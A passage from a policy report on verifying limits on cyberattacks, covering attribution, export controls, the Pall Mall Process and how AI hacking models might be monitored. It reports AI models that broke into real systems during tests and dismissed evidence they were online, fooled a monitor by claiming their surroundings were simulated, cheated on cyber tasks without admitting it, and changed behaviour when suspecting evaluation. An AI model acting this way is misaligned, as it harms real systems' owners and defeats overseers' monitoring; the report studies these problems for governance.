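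Some researchers have proposed an international body of non-governmental experts who would attribute attacks using an open, standard method. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* notes that the idea has not gained wide political support. Such a body's findings would be more credible than one government's accusations against another, but it would have little chance of learning who received the stolen files.

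### When an AI agent does the hacking

Many of the clues used to attribute cyberattacks come from human habits. An AI agent, a program that carries out a series of tasks with little supervision, has fewer of these habits because it can work at any hour and write in any language. Reports from late 2025 show how this may change the evidence.

In November 2025, the American AI company Anthropic reported that a group it linked with high confidence to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each attack. The group relied mostly on publicly available tools, which are little help in identifying who used them. The same month, Google described an experimental program that used an AI model to rewrite its own code.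 If such programs become common, investigators will find it harder to link break-ins by comparing code samples.

The attack on the 30 organisations also left a kind of evidence that older attacks did not. Because Claude ran on Anthropic's computers, the company could see the attackers' instructions, including their claim that they worked for a security firm and were testing its clients' defences. Such records can show what an attacker was looking for, and sometimes why, which a victim can rarely learn from its own network. But outsiders could not examine the records, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical details that would let others check its conclusion. A group that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines leaves no records with a provider.

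*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. There is probably no single answer for attribution either. AI can also help investigators compare thousands of break-ins, and attackers who use a foreign company's model run a new risk of being exposed.

AI agents would make the word "knowingly" harder to apply. A government could order an agent to map a foreign company's network, then claim that the agent had copied the company's trade secrets without instructions. The agent's logs might show whether this was true, but the government would hold them. Negotiators could avoid this problem by making each state responsible for whatever its agents take, whether or not anyone ordered it.

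### What watching for break-ins can verify

Monitoring outcomes avoids the main obstacle to inspection, which is the risk of exposing unrelated secrets. The United States could look for Chinese hackers on American networks without entering a Chinese building. Limits that can be checked this way are much easier to negotiate. The Stimson Center reports that some scholars favour regulating behaviour and outcomes for cyber operations, partly because this avoids having to define a cyber weapon.

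The method works better against large campaigns than against a few careful thefts. Suppose each victim has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a break-in and tracing it to the right country within a year. If the chances are independent, a state that carries out 50 break-ins has a 99 per cent chance of having at least one traced to it, compared with 41 per cent for five break-ins. But the chances are not independent if every break-in uses the same hidden route, as with the service providers that APT10 entered.

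Defenders may also find the evidence too late. Copying files leaves the originals in place, so a company may learn of the theft only when a competitor brings out a similar product, if at all. In February 2024, American agencies reported that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had had access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. The 2015 agreement did not forbid this, because the group was not stealing business secrets.

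A defender may eventually find access of that kind because it is on the victim's network. But an unused exploit, a trained team or an AI model that can break into computers stays with its owner and leaves no trace abroad until somebody uses it. A state could have built up all three without violating the 2015 agreement.

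## Export controls and codes of practice for hacking tools

Some governments have tried to control hacking tools before anyone uses them, by limiting who may sell them and to whom. A sale involves a buyer, a payment and often a licence, so a tool that is sold leaves more evidence than one that stays with its maker. The two main efforts are a set of export controls agreed in 2013 and a voluntary code of practice launched in 2025. Neither provides for inspections, and both leave states free to build their own hacking tools.

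### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods. It began in 1996 as the successor to a Cold War body in which any member could veto another's sales to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar members have no such veto. They agree by consensus on lists of items to control, and each government then writes its own rules and decides which sales to license. If one member refuses to license a sensitive item, another may approve essentially the same sale, as long as it notifies the others within 60 days.

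Nobody inspects exporters or their customers on behalf of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the Stimson Center notes that members cannot compel one another to follow the group's lists. China and Israel are not members, although Israeli law adopts the lists automatically. Russia is a member, and the United States has accused it of blocking new controls on quantum technology. The group still updates its lists, most recently at a meeting in December 2025, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

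### The 2013 entry on "intrusion software"

Around 2010, it emerged that governments with poor human rights records were buying European surveillance products, sometimes to use against journalists and activists. France and Britain proposed new export controls, which the Wassenaar members adopted in December 2013.

The entry defines intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protective measures. It must also either extract or change data, or alter the "standard execution path" of a program so that it runs instructions from outside. Exporters need a licence for systems and programs "specially designed" to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and for the technology for developing it, but not for the intrusion software itself.

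Suppose a police force installs a spying program on a journalist's phone. The program is intrusion software, but the controlled item is the system the police use to install and direct it. The journalist can therefore carry the infected phone across a border without an export licence. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* defended the entry by arguing that it covered the systems behind the spying and not the malware. People involved in the negotiations also told Just Security, an online law and policy journal, that they had not meant to control the exploits that researchers exchange. But the text covered more than they intended.

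### The American draft of 2015

In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed rules to carry out the agreement. The draft, published in the Federal Register as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It explicitly covered products for penetration testing, in which a firm attacks a client's network, with permission, to find weaknesses. It also covered "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Officials would normally have refused a licence for anything that supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. They could also have demanded parts of an applicant's source code.

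The department received almost 300 comments. Martin and Willis (2015) of Google estimated that the company would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, because the rules could cover emails, bug-tracking systems and even some conversations between engineers in different countries. They argued that nobody should need a licence to report a flaw to the company that can fix it. Cisco (2015), which makes network equipment, said it needed attackers' tools and techniques to test its own products.

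In his comment on the draft, Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, listed other defensive work that it would cover (Bratus, 2015). One example was a malware sandbox, a sealed environment in which antivirus companies run captured malware to see what it does. A sandbox is specially designed to communicate with intrusion software, so it fits the definition. Some tools that help ransomware victims also fit it, because they break the criminals' protections to recover the key to the locked files. Training courses would need licences if students practised breaking into deliberately weak programs. And because American law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, Bratus might have needed a licence to discuss research with his foreign graduate students.

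Officials replied that researchers could still exchange samples of malware and exploits, which the rules did not control. Bratus answered that a sample is little use without an explanation of how it works, and that a good explanation enables someone to build another. The draft exempted published research, but researchers often share their findings privately with a manufacturer first, so it can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it.

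The companies had a commercial interest in lighter rules, but many of their complaints followed directly from the draft's wording. The draft was also stricter than it had to be. The digital rights group EFF (2015) pointed out that Britain had implemented the same Wassenaar entry without interfering with vulnerability reports.

### The 2017 changes

The United States dropped the draft and returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate the entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes three main changes that the members agreed on in December 2017. They replaced the broad words "operation" and "communication with" with "command and control", which fits a sandbox less well. They exempted ordinary software updates. They also exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure (work with those responsible for repairing a flaw) or cyber incident response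 (work with those responsible for dealing with an attack).

The United States added the revised entry to its rules in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement. A new exception lets companies export the controlled items to most countries without a licence, with tighter limits on exports to governments and to countries that raise security concerns. An exporter cannot use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission.

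The table below shows how these controls affect some typical exports. It leaves out separate rules on encryption and secret listening devices, which cover some of the same products.

| Export from the United States | 2015 draft | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a reliable exploit, sent to a foreign manufacturer so that it can repair the flaw | Licence, unless already public | Exempt |
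| A penetration-testing system for a German bank | Licence | No licence, if the bank will test only systems it has permission to test |
| The same system for a private hospital in China | Licence | No licence, on the same condition |
| The same system for a Chinese government agency | Licence | Licence |
| A system for secretly entering phones, for the German police | Licence | Licence, because the phones' owners have not agreed |

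The bureau expected the 2021 rule to add about 170 licence applications a year from all American exporters, while Google alone had expected thousands under the draft. The bureau's estimate relies on rough assumptions about trade in items that nobody had counted separately before, but the burden on defenders clearly fell.

### The problem of defining a cyber weapon

The 2013 negotiators tried to define intrusion software by what it does, so that officials would not have to judge anyone's motives. Bratus (2015) argues in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* that they failed because software has no "standard" way of running except the one its developers intended. A program's code does not reveal that intent, and developers themselves disagree about whether some behaviour is a flaw or a feature. The definition therefore still depends on intent, but that of the vulnerable program's developers,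 which does not distinguish an attacker from a defender.

Researchers often demonstrate a flaw in Windows by making the vulnerable program open the calculator. This harms nobody, but it makes the program run instructions supplied from outside, just as an attack would. The requirement that intrusion software evade or defeat security measures does little to exclude defensive research. As Bratus points out, defenders have little interest in exploits that existing protections stop, so their most useful research concerns the ones that get through.

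The 2017 exemptions protect defenders by making the licence requirement depend on purpose again, but officials cannot check purpose at a border. Suppose an American researcher emails the details of an exploit to an engineer at a foreign software company. The email is exempt if the engineer wants to repair the flaw, but it needs a licence if the engineer is collecting exploits for an intelligence service. The email does not go through customs, and an official who read it would learn what the exploit does but not how the engineer will use it, which the researcher may not know either. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to a ministry within 48 hours, so even a report sent to get a flaw repaired may reach the Chinese state before anyone has repaired it.

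A rule about purpose can still work within one country. If a seller ignored obvious signs that a customer planned to break into other people's phones, prosecutors could use the seller's emails and contracts to prove it. But another government has no right to see those records, so it cannot confirm that the seller's government is enforcing the rule.

The Stimson Center reports that experts have never agreed on how to define a cyber weapon, partly because many tools become weapons only when someone uses them in a particular way. Each possible basis for a definition has its own gaps.

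| Basis | Example of a rule | Legitimate work it could catch | Hostile activity it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Control software that defeats protections and runs outside instructions | Research, training, recovery from ransomware | Entry with a stolen password |
| Purpose | Control the same software only if the holder plans to use it without permission | Little, if officials know the purpose | A holder who lies or later changes plans |
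| Recipient | Refuse sales to certain governments | Tools for those governments' network defenders | Sales through a broker in a third country |
| Target | Forbid entering hospital networks without permission | An uninvited researcher looking for flaws | Attacks on anything else; tools that nobody has used yet |

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process at a conference in London in February 2024. It concerns commercial cyber intrusion capabilities, which include spyware, vulnerabilities for sale and hackers for hire. British intelligence believes that about 100 countries have bought such products. The founding declaration, in the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), accepts a need for "legitimate and responsible" development and use of these capabilities and does not oppose the trade as such.

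A code of practice for governments followed in April 2025. Twenty-one governments supported it at its launch, according to the French Foreign Ministry. The United States joined within weeks, and Latvia and Belgium brought the total to 27 by October. The supporters include Italy, Greece, Hungary and Poland, where spyware companies operate or serious abuses have taken place. China and Russia are not among them. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, notes that Spain is also absent, as are Israel and India, where important suppliers are based.

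*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025) is voluntary. It recommends that governments license exports of hacking tools only to a specific user for a defined lawful purpose, and that they consider the risk that the buyer will violate human rights. It also recommends that they record who authorises their own use of these tools and have an independent body review that use. However, 17 of the code's 47 recommended practices are only to explore a measure. One of these measures is "reporting on oversight and control activities", so governments that support the code do not have to report anything. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, adds that the code does not forbid governments from buying high-risk spyware or require them to tell manufacturers about the flaws they buy or exploit.

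The trade is also hard for outsiders to trace. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) describes brokers and resellers as essential to the market and identifies their secrecy as a gap in current policy. A government may license a sale to a named reseller without learning who the end user will be.

*International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), from the industry coalition Cybersecurity Tech Accord, found little evidence that any signatory had changed its behaviour, and reported that seven signatories still hosted spyware companies or their infrastructure. Their presence does not breach the code, which allows a lawful industry. Without regular reports, outsiders would also struggle to notice if a government had quietly tightened its licensing.

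Fourteen governments then adopted guidelines for industry on 11 November, according to Martin (2026) in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*. Under the guidelines, companies should vet their customers, build in safeguards, monitor for abuse and stop selling when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. There are no penalties, but governments can pressure a company by refusing to buy from it or to license its exports. Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, reports that the United States backed the guidelines, while human rights groups said they fell short.

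Some critics think the process makes matters worse. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN human rights investigator, told Panagiotopoulos that it moves governments from denying that they use spyware to embracing it. *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar, 2026) calls for a binding, enforceable framework instead. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs credits the code with starting new debates inside governments. She thinks it will have little political effect without a way to hold signatories to account, but doubts that governments will accept one. Governments with weaker intelligence services in particular see commercial tools as important to their security.

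### Governments as customers

Demand is also growing among governments that can build their own tools. In August 2026, President Trump ordered a programme in which private American companies will break into the systems of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The memorandum creating it, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), allows surveillance and operations that disrupt or destroy systems. No operation may proceed until two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, have reviewed it and approved it in writing. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people or to count as a use of force under international law. Companies must report what they do, and the government may require each to post a bond of at least $1 million, which the company would forfeit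 if it broke its contract.

These controls are stricter than much of the Pall Mall code, and the programme may well be consistent with it. But American officials do all the checking, and part of the procedure is in a classified annex. The programme also gives companies a new reason to develop intrusion tools and hire people to use them, while the government that pays for this work is encouraging others to restrain the market.

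Foreign governments may find the operations hard to interpret. Under the memorandum, officials are to assume that a criminal group is independent of any state unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Some hackers work both for themselves and for a government, so an American company could enter the network of a group that China also employs. Chinese investigators who traced the intrusion would have trouble telling a police operation from espionage. The company's staff might also be breaking another country's anti-hacking laws, which Lawfare lists among the issues participants will have to consider.

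The memorandum does not exclude operations run by AI. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* recommends testing such systems on simulated networks first, making sure operators can shut them down, and keeping logs that nobody can alter. Foreign governments would not see these logs. The article also cites reports from June that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use its Mythos model for offensive operations. A government that relies on such tools has less reason to accept limits on them and takes a greater risk if it lets foreign inspectors see them.

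### Regulating behaviour instead of tools

The Stimson Center recommends regulating behaviour and outcomes instead of technologies. A treaty might forbid attacks on hospitals without mentioning software. It would not need a new definition each time the technology changed, and defenders could keep their tools. The center suggests several narrow agreements instead of one general treaty. UN members have already endorsed some voluntary norms about behaviour, including a norm against states knowingly letting others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations.

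The wording of the rule would determine how much a victim could verify. If the rule forbade only disrupting a hospital, a state could hide in the hospital's network for years without violating the rule. If it forbade entering the network at all, the hospital could detect a violation without working out the intruder's purpose. Governments might accept a ban on entry for a few kinds of target, but would be much less willing to give up spying on ministries, armies or telephone companies.

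Even a well-worded rule would leave the tools in place, as the 2015 US–China agreement did, so a state could comply for ten years and still be able to break the rule within a day. Large states might also expect few consequences for cheating, and the Stimson Center warns that any agreement without incentives to comply will be less effective.

The center looks for ideas in the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which covers conventional weapons and makes exporters assess how a buyer is likely to use them. A government must refuse a sale if it knows that the weapons would be used for genocide or attacks on civilians. Each party must also report its exports and imports every year, which is more than the Pall Mall code requires. But reporting has declined, more governments are keeping their reports private, and critics say that some parties still arm buyers who are likely to commit abuses. Reports on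 hacking tools would be harder to check, because software is easy to copy.

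## AI models that can carry out cyberattacks: what could be monitored

Export controls on hacking tools are designed for products that somebody builds to break into systems and then sells. But a company that trains an AI model to write and repair software may find that the model can also attack a network. A treaty limiting this ability would therefore have to cover chips, data centres and models that mostly serve ordinary customers.

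### What current models can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practice attacks. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range representing a small, weakly defended company network. The hardest range it has built since, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, without human help and by routes the designers had not intended. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

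GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in compute. It also notes that the simulated company had no security team watching for intruders, that a set-up error gave the model a head start, and that the model ran without the cyber safeguards meant to stop the public version from doing such work. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

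The result without safeguards is more relevant to a treaty between states, because a government with authority over a company could order it to remove the safeguards that restrain its customers.

Anthropic's models have also broken into other organisations' systems during cyber tests. Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents in September 2026. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Another stopped once it identified its target as real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode.

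Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and tended to dismiss good evidence that they were on the real internet. It found no sign that they had hidden their actions, worked with one another or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. Its checks before release had not revealed behaviour this serious. The incidents are evidence that skill in exercises can carry over to real networks. Treaty investigators would also need to consider accidents like these, because a company that finds an intruder may be unable to tell a state's operation from another company's test that went wrong.

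### Where a treaty could set a limit

The table lists six points between the chip factory and the attack where a treaty could set limits. One is the storage of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Point | Proposed check | Readiness in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Register each chip and count samples in data centres | Companies have sales records; states have no shared register | Smuggled chips, undeclared production and gaming chips |
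| Training runs | Declare large runs and confirm them with signed hardware records | Some chips can sign records; no system works between states | Split runs and more efficient methods |
| Specialised further training | Count it towards the original run's total and examine the data | Least developed | It needs few chips and resembles ordinary product work |
| Tests of finished models | Run the model on a cyber range | Governments and companies already do this by agreement | A poor result does not prove inability |
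| Storage of weights | Encrypt the file, log copies and limit outgoing traffic | Companies can do this themselves; outsiders cannot confirm it | A secret copy leaves the original in place |
| Access and use | Identify customers and search records for attacks | Companies do this on their own services | Downloaded and classified models leave the company no records |

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study led from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They assume difficult conditions, such as developers who can train a large model across many small sites and armed forces that use AI in secret.

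They are much less hopeful about cyberweapons themselves. In a footnote, they call robust agreements on creating them infeasible, because states can develop and stockpile them in secret. This is consistent with their optimism about data centres, because inspectors might be able to confirm which computations a declared data centre ran and still not know whether somebody had built an attack tool elsewhere.

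### Counting chips

AI developers need chips, data and algorithms. Harack and colleagues focus on the chips because physical objects are easier to control than information.

Chip accounting would resemble the material accounting used for uranium. Manufacturers would report the serial number of every advanced chip to a register, and owners would report when they bought, moved, sold or scrapped one. Inspectors would visit data centres to check whether the registered chips were there. The count could be more exact than for uranium, since inspectors would be counting numbered objects instead of measuring a bulk material.

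Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them to another site. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random from the register, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the country has moved only 1,000, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and the inspectors would have to ask to see almost 3,000 chips to bring it back to 95 per cent.

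A missing chip may also have an innocent explanation. If 2 per cent of a million chips fail each year, owners will scrap 20,000 of them. A government could hide 1,000 working chips by listing them among the scrapped ones, unless inspectors saw the broken chips before anyone destroyed them.

Sampling from the register cannot find chips that were never registered. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide for anyone to reconcile the register with the number of chips in the country. China also makes its own AI chips, which it would have to declare. Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful consumer graphics chips, sold for gaming, are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. A treaty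 would have to register these consumer chips too, limit what they can do, or accept the gap in coverage.

Satellite images, electricity data and intelligence could reveal a large undeclared data centre, but would be less likely to reveal a few racks of smuggled chips in an office building.

### What a training threshold would catch

A compute threshold requires a developer to declare any training run that uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The United States required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations from 2023 until January 2025. A treaty could use a similar figure, and inspectors would have to find undeclared runs above it.

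Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, about 40 per cent of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022. The time needed for a run at the threshold is

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A developer with 100,000 chips would finish the initial training in 29 days. It could then train the model further on a narrower subject, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. If this took 1 per cent as much compute, 1,000 chips could do it, also in 29 days.

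The next table compares these with a single attack like GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy. It assumes that a chip rents for $2 an hour, so $50 buys 25 chip-hours, and that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling.

| Activity | Operations | Chips and time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 10^26 | 100,000 for 29 days | 140 megawatts |
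| Further training | 10^24 | 1,000 for 29 days | 1.4 megawatts |
| One attack | At most about 4 × 10^19 | 5 for about 5 hours | 7 kilowatts |

A site that draws 140 megawatts needs a large electricity supply and cooling equipment that satellites can see, while one that draws 1.4 megawatts could be a single room in an ordinary data centre. Many companies and universities have 1,000 chips, which they use for drug research, translation and many other purposes.

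Lawmakers can count further training towards the threshold, as California's 2025 law on advanced AI does by adding a developer's later training of a model to the original total. Under such a rule, an owner would break the treaty by further training a model already over the threshold without declaring it. But inspectors would still have to find the 1,000 chips. They might also have to examine the training data to tell training in hacking from other software training, and a security company would have good reasons to give its model both.

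A state could also divide the original run among 100 sites with 1,000 chips each, and each site would look like an ordinary computing centre. Inspectors would have to add up the computation done at sites that might belong to different companies or be in different countries. The threshold would become less useful as training methods improved. If the compute needed to produce the same model halved each year, the run that took 100,000 chips would take 12,500 after three years, an eighth of the threshold. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities by doing more computation while they answer, without a new training run.

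Checking compliance with a training threshold would give inspectors hardly any information about how models are used. If they confirmed that a country had trained no new model, they still would not know what it was doing with the models it already had. The compute for one training run at the threshold is enough for about 2.8 million attacks, based on the amount per attack given in the table, and the 1,000 chips could carry out 960 attacks a day.

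### Attestation and the Oxford proposal

Serial numbers can show where a chip is, but to learn what it has been doing, inspectors could use attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip where the owner cannot read it. When the chip loads a program, it calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of the program, which would change if the program were altered, and signs the fingerprint with the key. An inspector with the manufacturer's matching public key can then confirm remotely that a genuine chip loaded that exact program.

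Some leading AI chips already have such features as part of confidential computing, which lets two parties run a calculation on private data and see only the result. But the same training code can teach a model to repair software flaws or to exploit them, depending on the data, so the hardware would have to record fingerprints of the data as well as the program. A state that extracted the key from one chip might also be able to forge that chip's records.

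The inspecting government would also have to trust the manufacturer. American officials would be very unlikely to trust a signature from a Huawei chip, and Chinese officials would have similar doubts about Nvidia. Harack and colleagues think it would take several years to design new verification functions into advanced chips and for those chips to spread. Proving that these functions had no covert purpose would also be extremely difficult, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

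Harack and colleagues therefore suggest putting much of the verification hardware outside the chip. A device with one narrow purpose, such as recording network traffic, can use older manufacturing methods. The parties could make it together, or test it thoroughly without breaking it. Harack and colleagues think states could design, build and install such devices in as little as several months of focused effort, though they have not shown this at scale.

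The device would be half of a larger system. The other half is a neutral data centre that the parties build, inspect and guard together. A check would proceed as follows:

1. Devices on the inspected state's network record fingerprints of the data passing between its computers, without revealing the data.
2. The state later sends the actual code, data and model to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
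3. Computers there calculate the fingerprints again. If they match, the state has supplied the same material that its own computers used.
4. Programs test the material against the treaty's rules, and only the result leaves the building.

Suppose the rule forbids undeclared further training on attacks against power stations. The neutral data centre could search the training data for such material and report only whether it had found any, so the other government would not learn what else the company had trained its model on.

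This design would be harder to evade than the fingerprints that laboratories might register for their notebooks, because a laboratory could keep a second notebook. A data centre could not easily send traffic around the network devices if inspectors had confirmed that it had no other connections and then watched the site continuously. This protection covers only sites that inspectors know about. The devices could also run alongside the chips' own confidential computing, so that a flaw in one system would not defeat both.

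Harack and colleagues acknowledge many unanswered questions about how hard it would be to use the network devices widely, how much it would cost and how long it would take. The neutral data centre would be an obvious target for spies because it would receive some of the most valuable secrets of rival states. The parties would also have to agree on which country to put it in and what would happen to it if one of them left the treaty.

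The tests may also cause disputes. The inspecting state would want to keep some secret so that the other side could not prepare for them. The inspected state would want assurance that a secret test was not extracting its trade secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest developing ways to prove that a private test does what its owner claims, though they accept that these may never be perfect.

### Tests of finished models

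A treaty could limit hacking ability directly by requiring inspectors to test each model before anyone used it. But defenders need much the same ability, so a maximum permitted score on a cyber range would deprive banks and hospitals, as well as attackers, of the best models.

If the parties did agree on a maximum score, success on a well-designed test would be good evidence that a model exceeded it, but failure would be weaker evidence that it did not. A model that fails all 12 of its runs on a range could still have a true success rate as high as 22 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. At that rate and $50 a run, an attacker would pay about $230 on average for each success. The model might also do better with more time, better instructions or a little further training.

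Scores can also overstate a model's skill. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five advanced models in a British study cheated on cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. A model that finds the answer by a shortcut may not have the skill the test was meant to measure. But finding an unintended route is part of the skill of hacking, which is partly why the Zero Energy result is impressive.

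Models also often suspect that they are being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that "several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening". 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of episodes in one pre-release test. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, or hide some of its ability. Its developer could also train it to do badly on anything that resembles an inspection.

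A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during its own audits and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection is sound and also applies to a treaty, because inspectors could not correct a score without knowing whether the model's suspicion had raised or lowered it.

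A model that believes it is in a simulation may show either less or more of its skill. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated and kept attacking. When Anthropic edited the record to make the real internet more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Believing that the exercise was harmless may therefore have made the model more willing to show its skill, but Anthropic's analysis gives reason to doubt how sincerely the model held that belief.

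Testing can also be dangerous. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber tests. The institute paused its highest-risk tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it was able to resume most testing by 1 October, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designed the tests. An international inspectorate would need at least this much protection. It would also need permission to test models without their safeguards, which developers may be reluctant to give foreign inspectors.

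### Weights, downloads and records of use

A trained model is a file. If it has a trillion weights of one byte each, the file is one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. An inspector who found the original in its declared place would not know how many copies existed.

Limiting outgoing traffic could slow theft over a network. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to send at a gigabit a second, but 93 days at a megabit a second. The devices in the Oxford proposal could perhaps confirm such a limit. The limit would suit a site that only trained models better than one that had to answer millions of customers, and it would not stop a government from ordering an engineer to take a drive out of the building. Encrypting the file so that only particular chips could decrypt it would help more, provided that nobody had already copied the unencrypted file.

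Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays at four to seven months, people could download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's skills by mid-2027. A treaty could forbid publication, which is easy to detect, but states could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. A state that had agreed not to train such a model could also download one and train it further.

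When a model stays on its developer's computers, the records of its use are a much better source of evidence, but there are an enormous number of them. Anthropic first looked for break-ins with an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 test transcripts, which missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Software can evidently search far more records than human inspectors could read, but it can also overlook important ones. Anthropic noticed the missed transcripts only in August, while assembling material for an outside investigation. A foreign inspector would also have to rely on the host to supply the records.

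The reviewing software can also be fooled. One of Anthropic's monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, caught the other incidents but would have missed this one because it accepted Claude Mythos 5's explanation that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that run live and block dangerous actions caught this kind of behaviour reliably in Anthropic's tests. Companies can therefore police their own services reasonably well, and a treaty could require it. Giving a foreign government access to the records would be much harder, because they contain customers' business plans, source code and private conversations.

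### Classified military use

The records that armed forces and intelligence services keep would probably matter most for a treaty on cyberattacks. Agencies may run models on classified networks where the developer cannot see what the models do. A foreign inspector who could see this would learn which targets the agency was studying and which flaws it knew about.

Negotiators might therefore exempt a small number of military chips, but even a small exemption could leave enough computing power for the work that the treaty was supposed to limit. If a country has a million chips and the treaty exempts 2 per cent of them, those 20,000 chips could complete the 10^26-operation training run in 145 days, or the specialised further training in a day and a half.

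Harack and colleagues suggest exploring portable data centres for such users. Inspectors would verify a container of computers, which the armed forces could then move to a secret location under continuous monitoring. This would hide the chips' location and might let the owner prove that their use had stayed within agreed rules. But the rules would have to specify what a military hacking model may do, and Harack and colleagues expect detailed limits on AI in weapons to remain hard to verify even after years of work. States could more easily keep ordinary AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspecting the data centres would not expose the equipment.

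### Daley's feedback loop

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security affects all of these checks. Daley argues that AI makes the trade-off worse, because trying to solve one verification problem can aggravate another. He considers a hypothetical treaty under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold. Undeclared runs would be forbidden, but declared ones could go ahead under monitoring. The treaty would aim to give warning rather than stop development.

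Suppose the first version of the treaty gives inspectors monthly totals of chip use. The inspected state worries that the totals will reveal how fast it could mobilise its computing power in a crisis, so it agrees only to rough figures. These are too imprecise to rule out a hidden run. Opponents in the other country's legislature point to that possibility and demand that inspectors also see network traffic. The traffic would reveal even more, so the inspected state becomes more reluctant.

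Better technology can speed up this cycle. Software that detects a hidden training run in electricity and chip data can also infer from that data when a company starts its experiments or which sites support national security. Future software may also extract more from stored data than anyone can now. A government deciding what to disclose has to allow for both, so better monitoring may lead it to disclose less.

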